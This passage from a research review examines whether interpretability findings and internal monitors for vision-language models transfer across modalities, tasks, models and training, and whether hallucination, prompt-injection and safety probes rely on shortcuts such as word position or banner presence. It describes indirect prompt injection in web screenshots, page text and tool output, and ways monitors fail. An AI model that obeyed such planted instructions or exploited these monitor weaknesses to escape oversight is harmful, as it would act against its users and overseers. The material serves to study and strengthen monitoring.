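These figures probably make the circuits look somewhat more separate than they are. Image circuits were about twice as large as text circuits, so an average text circuit wholly inside an average image circuit would still score only 47%. Circuit searches are also noisy. In Méloux and colleagues' text models, repeated searches on redrawn data overlapped by only 56%. Nikankin and colleagues compared their circuits with random ones, but not with a second search in the same modality. Still, neither effect seems large enough to explain an overlap of 12%.

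Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the separate components perform the same function. They replaced part of the circuit for a text task with the corresponding part of the image circuit, and measured the faithfulness of the hybrid. They did this in both directions, for the components at the question's words, at the data positions and at the last token. On their scale, 0 means that the replacements were no better than random components and 1 means that the hybrid was as faithful as the original circuit. Replacing the components at the question's words or at the last token reduced faithfulness only slightly, but replacing those at the data positions was as bad as using random components.

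So an auditor who knows how a VLM handles a text question can reuse much of the description for images, apart from how the model takes in the picture, but not the list of components. For example, she might use text prompts to find the heads that recall the usual colour of strawberries, ablate those heads while showing the model a photograph, and still get "red". She might then conclude that the answer came from the picture, when other heads had recalled the colour. A monitor that tracks only the heads found with text could miss this recall too. The swapping test suggests that such a monitor might still be useful, because the borrowed components must have carried useful information even on prompts for which the search had not selected them. But the test measured only whether a circuit still worked, so an alarm threshold set on text prompts might be wrong for images.

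Since the circuits differed in function mainly at the data positions, Nikankin and colleagues looked there for the cause of the accuracy gap. They found that visual tokens gradually come to resemble the matching text tokens, but only in later layers, after much of their information has already moved on to the question's words. To make the mature tokens available sooner, they used a method called back-patching:

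1. Run the model on the image and question, and store the visual tokens' states at a late layer, or at three or five neighbouring ones.
2. Run it again on the same input, and overwrite the visual tokens' states at earlier layers with the stored ones.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the answer.

Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, it rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points. These gains are for the best of many pairs of layers the researchers tried, which favours a positive result. About a quarter of the total gain on the five tasks came from one model on one task, Pixtral judging the mood of a scene. Still, back-patching text tokens, a control that gives the model the same extra computation, helped less in about 79% of cases, which supports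 the explanation.

Back-patching shows that a description can lead to a repair without a list of components. But the best layers to patch varied even within one model. In Gemma, patching from layer 23 back to layer 3 worked best for judging mood, and from layer 34 to layer 24 for naming colours in order. The method improved accuracy least on the facts task, which depends most on stored knowledge. The gain was only 0.3 to 2.4 points, and in Qwen and Gemma the text control did better for more than half of the layer pairs. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising people and landmarks may need more processing at the question's words.

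### Between tasks and prompts

A new task can change the visual tokens themselves if its text comes before the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a question followed by a picture of coloured shapes. The questions were about how many shapes had some property, whether any did, or which shape was above or beside another.

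Probes on the visual tokens could detect whether an object was relevant to the question. Their accuracy started at chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took the average difference between an object's states when the question referred to it and when it did not, then added the resulting vector to another object's states. In one example, adding the vector to a blue cross made a model count it among the green shapes and answer "2". This worked about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Vectors from one task usually worked on the others, but the vector from the spatial task did not work for counting. Vectors made from the simple shapes also worked on photographs.

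An overseer could therefore reuse a direction in the model's internal values even where she can't reuse a list of heads. For example, if a doctor asks about a shadow on the left lung, a monitor might check whether the model has marked that region as relevant. The evidence doesn't yet support this use. Song and colleagues intervened only on questions the model had answered correctly, and they tuned the strength and the layers for each task. A random vector could also turn "yes" into "no" if it was strong enough to damage the object's representation, so they kept the strength below that level.

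Prompts also changed how strongly the visual tokens represented an object's properties. The researchers defined a direction for each colour and shape using images without any preceding text:

direction for red = average state of red objects − average state of all objects

How far an object's state extends along this direction measures how strongly the model represents the object as red. Compared with a prompt that only described the objects, telling the model to focus on colour or shape strengthened the corresponding directions, most of all in late layers. Freezing the relevant object's tokens partway through the model weakened the model's preference for the right answer over the other object's colour or shape, so the late changes contribute to the answer.

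This is a problem for a monitor that compares the colour in the visual tokens with the colour in the answer. A threshold chosen with one prompt may be too high or too low with another, even for the same photograph of a strawberry. Developers often place standing instructions before a conversation, and so before the image, and an overseer would have to recalibrate the monitor whenever the instructions changed.

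Located heads can be more stable than this when the task stays the same and only the wording or the picture changes. Gandikota and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B name the letter inside a given shape and found that it relies mainly on three groups of heads. Binding heads match the named shape to its panel, relay heads carry the panel's position to the last token, and gaze heads use the position to read the letter. The researchers identified all three groups on rows of panels, then reused the same heads on grids, columns and photographs with the shapes drawn over them. In these new settings, copying the binding heads' outputs from another run moved the answer to that run's panel in 85% to 97% of cases, which is about as often as on the original rows, or more often.

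Copying the binding heads' outputs at the name of the shape worked much less well when the question went on for two more sentences after naming the shape. It changed the answer in only about half of cases. When the researchers also copied the outputs at the words that followed, the figure rose to 87%. So the same heads were doing the same job, but at more positions. A circuit search that treats a head at each position as a separate component would find a different circuit for the longer question. A monitor should probably read its heads at every word of the question, since the question's length isn't known in advance.

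The list of gaze heads was less reliable when the task asked for other visual content. When the researchers searched for gaze heads using tasks where the model had to name a shape or a drawn object instead of a letter, they found a partly different set. Basu and colleagues had similarly found that LLaVA used additional middle layers for questions with a second condition.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* compares the attention heads that matter most for two tasks that seem closely related, recognising an object and giving the coordinates of a box around it. The tasks shared two of their ten most important heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, they shared 15 to 20, depending on the model. In the smaller LLaVA, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of 50 would share only two or three, so the tasks do rely partly on the same heads.

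The tasks are linked despite the limited overlap. Ablating the heads that matter for recognising objects also made the models much worse at locating them, probably because a model has to identify an object before it can place a box around it. Someone who monitors only the heads for locating objects may therefore notice an error without seeing where it started.

### Between models

The same study compared models from two families, LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and InternVL-3.5 (8 billion). For every test image, the researchers made a second version with the object removed and the background filled in. They copied each head's output from the run on the original image into the run on the altered one and measured how much of the lost ability this restored.

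The few heads that mattered were mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. Part of the gap arises because InternVL has 36 layers and the smaller LLaVA has 32. As a share of depth, the ranges are about 34% to 50% in the smaller LLaVA and 44% to 61% in InternVL. An overseer who used LLaVA's layer numbers would still miss most of the heads that matter in InternVL.

In both families, models could hardly locate an object after the researchers replaced its visual tokens with an average value. When they enlarged objects by copying some of their tokens into the surrounding area, the predicted boxes grew to match. They conclude that a model draws its box around whatever area contains the object's tokens, almost regardless of how those tokens are arranged.

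That conclusion fits LLaVA better than InternVL. Shuffling the tokens within an object's outline left the score for locating objects at 35% in the smaller LLaVA and lowered it from 47% to 45% in the larger one. In InternVL, the score fell from 73% to 38%. The researchers call the loss slight, but a drop of about half means that InternVL depends on the arrangement to some extent. InternVL also receives each picture twice, as a small overview and as detailed tiles. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview lowered the score by 36 points, compared with 10 for the tiles. A monitor for InternVL would therefore need to distinguish between the two sets of visual tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 has only one.

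Model families differ in encoder, language model and training data, so a difference in results between them could have many causes. Gandikota and colleagues also compared four sizes within one family, Qwen3-VL, and searched for the heads again in each. The upper half of the table shows how often the answer moved to the chosen panel when they copied information about that panel from another run through one group of heads. The lower half shows how often the model kept its original answer when they stopped the same group from reading its usual source.

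| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied through binding heads: answer moved | 86.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Copied through relay heads: answer moved | 84.5% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Copied through gaze heads: answer moved | 63.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Binding heads blocked: answer kept | 12.0% | 57.5% | 84.9% | 100.0% |
| Relay heads blocked: answer kept | 3.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 100.0% |
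| Gaze heads blocked: answer kept | 25.5% | 95.5% | 88.2% | 100.0% |

The upper half is encouraging for reuse, because the three groups exist at every size and can each redirect the answer. The lower half is more worrying, because blocking any of the groups ruins most answers in the smallest model but none in the largest, which must have other routes. An auditor who had studied only the 8-billion-parameter model would have concluded that nearly everything passes through the relay heads, which is not true of the largest model.

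Most evidence about located components comes from smaller models, so it may lead us to underestimate how many backup routes larger ones have. The table can't establish a general trend, because it covers only one model family and one artificial task. The relay heads in the largest model are also only 16 of 4,096, so a larger group might have proved necessary. Backup routes aren't always hard to find. The 8-billion-parameter model also picks up the letter from the image at the words between the name of the shape and the last token. When the researchers blocked that route together with the gaze heads, only 2.6% of answers survived.

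The list of heads carried over poorly between model sizes. An earlier ranking of gaze heads, made for the 8-billion-parameter model, identified 100 heads that could redirect its answer in 64% of cases. When Gandikota and colleagues used heads with the same numbers in other models, they redirected the answer in 56% of cases at 4 billion parameters and 10% at 2 billion. The smallest model has fewer layers and half as many heads in each, so the numbers don't correspond and the failure means little. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters have the same layout, but nothing in the architecture requires heads with the same number to have the same function, so the partial success is interesting. Still, 56% is well below the 76% achieved with heads identified in the 4-billion-parameter model itself.

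Even the description fit some model sizes better than others. When several panels contain the named shape, the model has to list their letters and keep track of its progress. The two larger models do this with a cursor, the position in the image up to which the list is complete. Copying the cursor from another run made them continue from the corresponding panel in at least 98% of cases. This worked in 53% of cases for the model with 4 billion parameters and 22% for the one with 2 billion. These smaller models often seemed to keep a count of the letters instead.

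The researchers also tested five models from other families, using only tests that don't require searching for heads. When later words had no access to the name of the shape, all five models lost 69% to 80% of their answers, so each depends on information at that word. In LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Pixtral, as in Qwen3-VL, copying the state at the last token moved the answer to another panel in 66% to 84% of cases. In Gemma-3 and Idefics3, it did so in only 31% and 39% of cases, not far above the 25% expected by chance with four panels. These two models may spread the position over several tokens. Three of the five models could produce lists reliably, and all three used a cursor.

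This agrees with other comparisons. Lietzow and colleagues found heads that switch between image and memory in all three model families they examined, though the heads did not all work in the same way. A general description therefore seems a good starting point for an unfamiliar model, but it has to be confirmed in that model before anyone relies on it. The best location for a probe can also carry over. Kogilathota and colleagues found that it was the last token of the question in seven of the eight models they tested.

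Reusing a search procedure is safer than reusing its results, but the procedure can also fail. Many searches use gradients to estimate the effects of patching instead of measuring them directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared the two methods in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which control robots by adding a module for generating movements to a VLM. The study altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and looked for the layers in the movement module that reacted. The estimates closely matched real patching in GR00T but not in π0.5.

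The locations differed too. In GR00T, the effect of language was concentrated in early layers that read the VLM's output at regular intervals, while in π0.5 it appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. This is indirect evidence about VLMs, because Wulff and Cangelosi examined only the movement modules. But Nikankin and colleagues' circuit searches also relied on gradients, in a refined form, so an overseer who applies that method to a new model should check a sample of its estimates by actual patching. Song and colleagues also had to adapt their procedure to a second model. For Qwen, they built their vectors partly from negated questions, such as how many shapes are *not* red. In InternVL3, the vectors for counting and yes-or-no questions worked poorly until they left out the negated questions.

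All the VLMs in these comparisons have public weights, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. An outside overseer of a closed model can't test a list of attention heads or search for the heads herself, so she would have to rely on the developer to do both. At most, she could use a description taken from an open model.

### After further training

Developers keep training models after release, or adapt them to a particular job, so an overseer needs to know whether findings about where the old version uses knowledge still apply. Basu and colleagues found that LLaVA recalls facts in earlier layers than Vicuna, its text-only predecessor. This suggests that such training can change where a model recalls facts, although part of the difference may come from their method.

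The study of reinforcement learning by Zhang, Liao and colleagues follows one model through training. In 150 training steps, the success rate of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 2% to 81% in the card game and from 16% to 78% on the frozen lake. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the accuracy of a probe on the language model's middle layer rose from 48% to 64%. Most of the improvement in the later layers came within the first three of ten checkpoints, so even a short round of training can change a model's internal values considerably.

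Attention changed much less, with the average for text tokens falling by just over 1%. The researchers also tried adding attention in the untrained model. Directing it to the image in the later half of the layers raised accuracy on questions about the lake from 29% to 34%, while directing it to the text lowered accuracy to 23%. The gains in the other three environments were only one to three points.

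Zhang, Liao and colleagues did not locate heads before and after training, so we can only infer whether a map of heads made before training would still hold afterwards. If training mainly taught the model to use visual information it already had, the general description of how it answers might still apply. A list of specific heads is less likely to, because a few important heads can change a great deal while the average over many heads and thousands of visual tokens stays almost constant. Thresholds are probably the most fragile, since a monitor that raises an alarm when too little attention falls on the image could become too lenient if training raised attention to the image in general.

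Probes on the vision encoder stayed about as accurate throughout training, but an old probe might not keep working. The researchers point out that the representation may have drifted even though a probe can still read the same facts from it. One also can't assume that every kind of further training changes a model in the same way. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate 2,400 expert solutions in each environment, its answers to questions about the pictures did not improve.

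Testing an existing list of heads takes far less computing than making a new one. Gandikota and colleagues ranked the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by patching each one separately on 200 pairs of inputs, which took about 230,000 patched runs per ranking. Patching all the listed heads together on 500 new pairs takes 500 runs, plus another 500 with random heads for comparison. An overseer could repeat this test after every update and search again only if the old heads had lost much of their effect. The test would not detect a new route that training had added beside the old one. To check for one, the overseer would also have to block the old heads and see whether the model could now do the task without them.

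## Whether monitors detect what their scores suggest

A monitor for invented objects could get a good AUROC without comparing the words with the picture. It could simply flag every object that a VLM names late in a description, because VLMs make more of their mistakes there. If a model started making its mistakes early, the monitor would fail, and no one could have predicted this from its AUROC.

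Cases with and without a problem usually differ in several ways. An AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores separate the two groups, but it doesn't show which difference the scores depend on. To find out, researchers compare the monitor against simple rules, change one feature of the input at a time, remove the image, or test the monitor in a new setting.

### Word position and invented objects

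*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published methods for detecting objects that a VLM mentions but the image doesn't contain. Six open models with up to 13 billion parameters described 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset that lists the objects in each photograph. A mentioned object counted as a hallucination if it wasn't on that list.

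None of the seven methods trains a classifier. Two are black-box methods, which use how unlikely the word was or how uncertain the model was when it chose the word. The other five are white-box methods:

- SVAR adds up the attention from the word to the image.
- PAS adds up the attention from the word to the earlier part of the description.
- Contextual Lens looks for the visual token whose vector is most similar to the word's.
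- GLSim combines a similar comparison with the word's similarity to the last token of the prompt.
- Internal Confidence converts the visual tokens into vocabulary scores and checks how strongly any of them predicts the word.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with a rule that uses only the word's position in the description, counted in tokens. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Word position | Best black-box method | Best white-box method |
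|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.832 | 0.736 | 0.834 (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.834 | 0.734 | 0.840 (PAS) |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.885 | 0.825 | 0.891 (PAS) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.739 | 0.685 | 0.793 (SVAR) |
| InternVL2 8B | 0.770 | 0.658 | 0.810 (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.722 | 0.673 | 0.802 (GLSim) |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.719 | 0.813 (SVAR) |

Dividing the position by the length of the description raised the average to 0.805. This adjusted rule beat every white-box method in the two LLaVA models. White-box methods had a clearer advantage in the three newer models at the bottom of the table, where the best of them beat the unadjusted rule by four to eight points.

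An overseer who only wants to know which words in an ordinary description to double-check could therefore use each word's position, which takes no computing and no access to the model's internals. But position doesn't show whether the model saw the object. White-box methods seem to offer a way to find that out, so it matters whether they measure something other than position.

In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the scores of every white-box method except Internal Confidence rose closely with position. That alone doesn't show that the scores depend on it, because a method that really detected hallucinations would also give higher scores to later words. Chen and colleagues separated the two possibilities with a pair of interventions on objects named in the fifth sentence or later:

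1. Remove. They deleted all the complete sentences before the object and computed its score again. The word now comes earlier, but the model has also lost the content of those sentences.
2. Replace. They put bland sentences of similar length in place of the originals, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. The model loses most of the content, but the word stays roughly where it was.

Scores fell when the sentences disappeared. The part of the fall that replacement doesn't reproduce is the part due to position:

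share due to position = (fall after removal − fall after replacement) / fall after removal

If removal lowered a score by 1.00 and replacement lowered it by 0.33, replacement would avoid 67% of the drop. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, this share was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Neither intervention could affect Internal Confidence, because it uses only the visual tokens, which come before the description.

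The two attention methods may depend so heavily on position because a head's attention weights add up to 1. If a head spread them evenly over LLaVA's 576 visual tokens and the description so far, the description would receive 3% of the attention after 20 tokens (20/596) and 15% after 100 (100/676). PAS would rise and the attention to the image that SVAR measures would fall, whatever the words were.

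The percentages describe changes in scores, so a method whose score changes mostly with position could still detect some hallucinations for other reasons. The percentages also come from an older model. Chen and colleagues found less dependence on position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, though the attention methods still showed some. The hallucination labels also contain errors, because a program matched words without considering context. If a description called an empty park a good place for people to relax, the program would count "people" as a hallucination. The researchers left out the word "orange" because the models often used it for the colour, but they reached the same conclusions when they included it.

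### Departures from each head's usual behaviour

SVAR and PAS average over attention heads, which loses information if the heads behave differently. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the heads separate. For each word, it measures how each head's attention is split among four sources: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the image, the user's text and the answer so far.

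The researchers first tested six simple signatures of hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using descriptions of 500 photographs and 9,000 yes-or-no questions about which objects those photographs contain. None of the signatures was stable. Low attention to the image accompanied hallucinations in some heads and correct words in others, and the overall relationship reversed between the questions and the descriptions. An alarm triggered whenever a few located heads direct little attention to the image may therefore work for one task and fail for another.

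What did recur was a departure from each head's own habits. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's four shares over correct words to get its usual behaviour, then measured

departure = (current share − usual share) / usual spread

If a head normally directs 40% of its attention to the image, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the share is 25% when the model writes "elephant", the departure is −3 standard deviations. The researchers split the data in half and found a similar pattern of departures on hallucinated words in both halves, with a cosine similarity between 0.76 and nearly 1, depending on the model and task.

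The pattern is only partly localised. The 10% of heads with the largest departures in one half of the data accounted for 21% to 33% of the total departure in the other half, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. Most of the departure was therefore in other heads, and a monitor restricted to the top 10% could miss much of it.

Wang and colleagues' detector is a linear probe on all heads at once. It uses three ratios per head instead of the four shares because the shares always sum to 1. Its AUROC averaged 0.932 across six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and four test collections. It was 0.970 on yes-or-no questions and 0.895 on longer answers.

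The researchers accounted for word position when they analysed the pattern, but not when they evaluated the detector. In the analysis, they paired each hallucinated word with a correct word at a nearby position in the same description, and the departures were still reproducible. Removing the normal trend with position changed their measures by only about 0.03. They reported no comparison between the detector and a rule based on position, even though one of the detector's four sources is the answer so far, whose share tends to grow as the answer gets longer.

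Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, because both teams used COCO photographs and similar labels. For descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, position alone scored 0.834 and the Role-Break detector scored 0.929. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.739 and 0.970. The teams used different pictures and only the detector had training data, but gaps this large suggest that the detector uses more than position. Position also can't explain the detector's results on yes-or-no questions, because there it always reads the answer word.

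The detector's accuracy says little about departures as such. When Wang and colleagues stopped averaging over heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC on descriptions rose from 0.827 to 0.926. Subtracting each head's usual behaviour then added nothing. A linear probe gives the same result either way, because

w · (x − usual) + b = w · x + (b − w · usual)

and fitting can adjust the constant to compensate. The probe would work just as well if nobody had thought of usual behaviour, so its AUROC is no evidence for that explanation. Wang and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the departures cause a hallucination, result from it or reflect a partial attempt by the model to correct itself.

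The AUROC for yes-or-no questions is also a poor guide to how many of the model's own mistakes the detector catches. For every question, the researchers supplied both "yes" and "no" as the answer and tested whether the detector could identify the wrong one. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers about 86% of these questions correctly by itself, so it would not have given most of the wrong answers in the test. The probability that the model assigned to the supplied answer already separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.970 for the detector. A more realistic test took the model's own answers and reversed those that the detector flagged. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.3%, and from 83.5% to 91.3% on a second collection that also asks about attributes and relations, so the detector does catch some of the model's own mistakes.

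### Malicious instructions or any added text

VLMs can also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing what to click. A web page may contain instructions for such an agent to do something its user never asked for, which is called indirect prompt injection. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a linear probe to detect these instructions from the internal values of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

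The researchers used 80 recorded web tasks, with 48 for training, 20 for testing and 12 held in reserve. At one step of each task, they added a malicious instruction as a banner on the screenshot. In separate versions, they put it in the page's underlying text or in text returned by a software tool. The model saw the recorded correct actions at every step, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have obeyed the instruction. The label means only that the researchers had added one.

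On screenshots, the probe's AUROC was 0.998. But the 20 positive cases had a banner and the roughly 200 negative ones didn't, so a banner detector would have done equally well. Li and colleagues therefore made three new versions of each attacked screenshot. They kept the banner's position, font and colour, but its text was scrambled, replaced with a harmless instruction, or removed to leave a blank coloured rectangle. They scored these versions without retraining the probe.

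| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of malicious banner against this one | Pairs in which the malicious banner scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 | 55% |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 90% |
| Blank rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 | 100% |

The first column of results shows that the probe would flag almost any text in the banner. The second is more informative because it compares the malicious banner directly with each substitute. The probe separated the malicious banner almost perfectly from a blank rectangle, so it reacts to more than a coloured box. But it could not separate the malicious banner from gibberish, which should have scored lower if the probe were detecting malice.

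However, the harmless instructions usually scored lower than the malicious ones, so the probe may be partly sensitive to meaning. Typography could also explain the difference, because the scrambled banners kept the attack's punctuation and mix of capitals, while the harmless instructions had their own wording. There were only five harmless instructions, too few to decide between these explanations.

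Li and colleagues reject the claim that the probe ignores content. With 20 test tasks, the 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled text runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible. They designed the controls after seeing the high score and describe their results as a cautionary case from one model and one collection of tasks. In a check on a version with 32 billion parameters, a probe also separated clean from attacked screenshots, but the check used eight test tasks and none of the controls.

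For the instructions hidden in text, the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier with four simple features scored 1.000 in both cases. Its features were the step number, the number of steps in the task, the prompt's length and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. The last feature is enough to separate the cases, since it is zero for every clean case and positive for every case with added text. The researchers could compute it only because they had both versions, so nobody could use this classifier on real traffic. The classifier scored 0.614 on screenshots, where the banner adds hardly any text to the prompt.

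The baseline separates the cases perfectly without reading the text, so even a high probe score would not have been evidence of reading. This is a criticism of the test more than of the probe. A more direct comparison counts against the probe itself. When Li and colleagues scored malicious text against harmless added text of roughly the same length, the probe gave the harmless version the higher score in 70% of tasks for text in the page and 85% for text from a tool.

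### The image, the request or both

Some requests are dangerous only when paired with certain images. Asking how to serve the dish in a photograph is unsafe only if the food is spoiled, and asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless. A safety monitor for such cases has to use the image and the request together. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined whether probes do this.

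The researchers first examined five public test collections and found that a monitor can score well on all of them from the image alone. In three, a simple classifier that used only colours and other pixel statistics separated safe from unsafe cases with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00. In a fourth, MSSBench, each of the 578 pictures kept the same label across several requests. The researchers also trained probes on the visual tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, which cannot contain the request because it comes after the image. On photographs not used in training, these probes still scored 0.88 to 0.90 on MSSBench and on the fifth collection, VSCBench. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a monitor detects what the user wants.

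Pairing each photograph with one harmless and one harmful request prevents a monitor from doing better than chance using the image alone. But when Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did this for 198 photographs, a probe could identify the harmful requests without the photograph. With a plain grey picture in its place, a probe on Qwen3-VL scored 0.965, slightly more than the 0.939 of a probe at the same layer with the photograph. Removing all pairs that contained any of 80 hazard terms didn't help, because the harmful requests were still recognisable from their phrasing.

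Their final test closes both shortcuts by combining two scenes with two requests. With the dish, the four cases are:

| | Describe it | How should I serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | safe | safe |
| Spoiled food | safe | unsafe |

The probe has to give the unsafe case, "How should I serve it?" asked about the spoiled dish, the highest score of the four. A rule that uses only the request gives this question the same score with either dish, so it can only guess between them. A rule that uses only the image gives the spoiled dish the same score with either request, so it also has to guess. Neither rule can be right in more than half of the groups. In 600 such groups, divided between training and testing, probes on a middle layer ranked the unsafe case first 95.8% of the time for Qwen3-VL and 93.0% for SmolVLM2.

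So the models' internal values contain information from both the scene and the request, but the models may not combine it. The researchers ran each model once with only the image and once with only the request, joined the two sets of internal values, and trained a probe on the result. The probe was right 93.0% of the time for Qwen3-VL and 85.9% for SmolVLM2, although neither model had processed the two inputs together.

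Addition alone could explain this result. Suppose a linear probe gives one point for spoiled food and one for a request to act. The four cases then score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the unsafe one scores highest. A monitor can use this sum with a threshold between 1 and 2, so the result is useful for monitoring, but it is weaker evidence of how the model itself assessed the danger. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not measure the safety of the models' answers, and at the last layer they examined, the joint probes did worse than probes on separately processed inputs. The harmless requests for a description also came from only eight templates, which a probe might have learned to recognise.

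Hallucination detectors can take the same kind of shortcut. Chen and colleagues replaced each photograph with a blank grey image but kept the original description and labels. A detector that checks words against the picture should then do no better than chance. Internal Confidence and the two black-box methods fell to about chance. The performance of SVAR and PAS hardly changed in the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so their success there did not depend on what the photograph showed. SVAR's performance did drop in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4.

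Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. If a model would still produce the invented object without the photograph, the mistake probably came from habits of language, such as expecting a fork beside a plate. If the object disappeared, the photograph had contributed to the mistake. They compared methods by AUPRC, roughly the share of flagged words that are hallucinations, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, every white-box method beat the black-box ones by 0.12 to 0.24 on hallucinations that persisted without the photograph. The white-box methods had no consistent advantage on hallucinations that the photograph had contributed to.

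Hallucinations that persist without the photograph resemble answers drawn from memory, so a monitor of memory would need to do well on them. But using a word's position in the description also worked better than the black-box methods on some of them. The advantage could come from information about the word's source or from the word appearing late in the description, and the sorting alone doesn't show which.

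### New prompts, new pictures and new models

Descriptions usually begin with large, obvious objects and end with small ones, which are harder to recognise. This order may be why position works so well. Chen and colleagues reversed it by asking the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, as an app for blind users might. For a fair comparison, they used only objects that appeared in both the ordinary and reversed descriptions. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA then made many of its mistakes early, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. They also fell in the three newer models, but by less.

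Methods that fail for different reasons can compensate for one another. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the scores from several methods, starting with position and adding the methods most dependent on it first. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, where about 23% of the mentioned objects were hallucinations, the AUPRC rose as follows:

| Signals in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
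| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + both black-box methods | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position, as expected if they measure much the same thing. The black-box methods are weak individually but contributed as much as Internal Confidence. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone. Because it includes position, part of its success depends on the usual order of description. The full combination also worked best in the other models, but the contributions of the individual methods varied.

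New pictures can worsen a probe's performance as much as a new prompt can. Researchers normally test a probe on cases left out of its training data, but those cases may still use photographs from the training data. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues divided MSSBench by request, 58.5% of its cases shared a photograph with another part of the split. With this split, a probe on Qwen3-VL with a threshold aimed at 5% false alarms caught 88% of the unsafe cases, compared with 30% when every test photograph was new.

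Probes did worse when moved from one safety collection to another, with AUROC falling to between 0.48 and 0.67. Probes trained on MSSBench raised false alarms on 55% to 80% of the safe cases in VSCBench. A new threshold could correct this, but the transferred probes then caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe cases on average. Probes trained on the same collection they were tested on caught 30% to 41%, even with new photographs. Changing the threshold changes how many cases a probe flags but not how it ranks them, and the transferred probes no longer reliably ranked unsafe cases above safe ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar failure within one task, where a probe trained on malicious text in pages and tool outputs scored 0.512 on banners.

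It isn't known whether the Role-Break signal transfers between models. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each of their six models and never applied one model's detector to another. Their results show that the procedure works in several models, but not whether the same heads matter in each. Direct transfer would often be impossible because the number of heads differs between models. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has ordinary attention in only eight of its 32 layers, so the researchers could use just 128 heads.

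Fixed formulas don't transfer reliably either. GLSim had an AUROC of 0.835 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.647 in Qwen3-VL. Chen and colleagues had one model write the description and computed the detection scores from another model's internal values. GLSim did worst with Qwen3-VL's internal values, whichever model wrote the text. This hints that the problem is in how Qwen3-VL represents things rather than how it describes pictures, though the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

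Fitting a new detector for each model may be practical. The Role-Break detector for LLaVA-1.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.936 on yes-or-no questions when trained on 50 correct and 50 hallucinated answers, which an overseer could label in an afternoon. With the full training set, it reached 0.969.

Good results on ordinary inputs do not show that a monitor would withstand deliberate attempts to evade it.

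### Control tests for a monitor of memory

The same few tests recur in these studies, and an overseer could apply them to monitors that nobody has built yet. For example, a monitor might flag an answer as drawn from memory when the located heads in Qwen2.5-VL direct little attention to the image. It might have a high AUROC on recoloured pictures of strawberries and other objects.

1. Compare it with rules that use no internal values. Word position, Li and colleagues' four features and the classifier based on pixel statistics all served this purpose. Here the rivals would be the probability of the answer, the length of the question and the presence of a word such as "usually" in the prompt. If one of them did as well, the attention heads would have added nothing.

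2. Compare cases that differ only in the property of interest. The scrambled banners and the spoiled dish are examples. For the memory monitor, the overseer could ask for the colour *in the picture* every time and show only recoloured objects. Some answers would name the colour shown and others the usual one. The wording and the odd colours would then be the same in both groups, so neither could explain a difference in attention. This test suits models that make the mistake often.

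3. Take away the input that the monitor is supposed to track. If the model names a colour for the strawberry in a blank grey picture, the answer can't have come from the picture, and the alarm should sound. A grey picture is unusual enough to disturb attention by itself, so silence would be stronger evidence against the monitor than an alarm would be in its favour.

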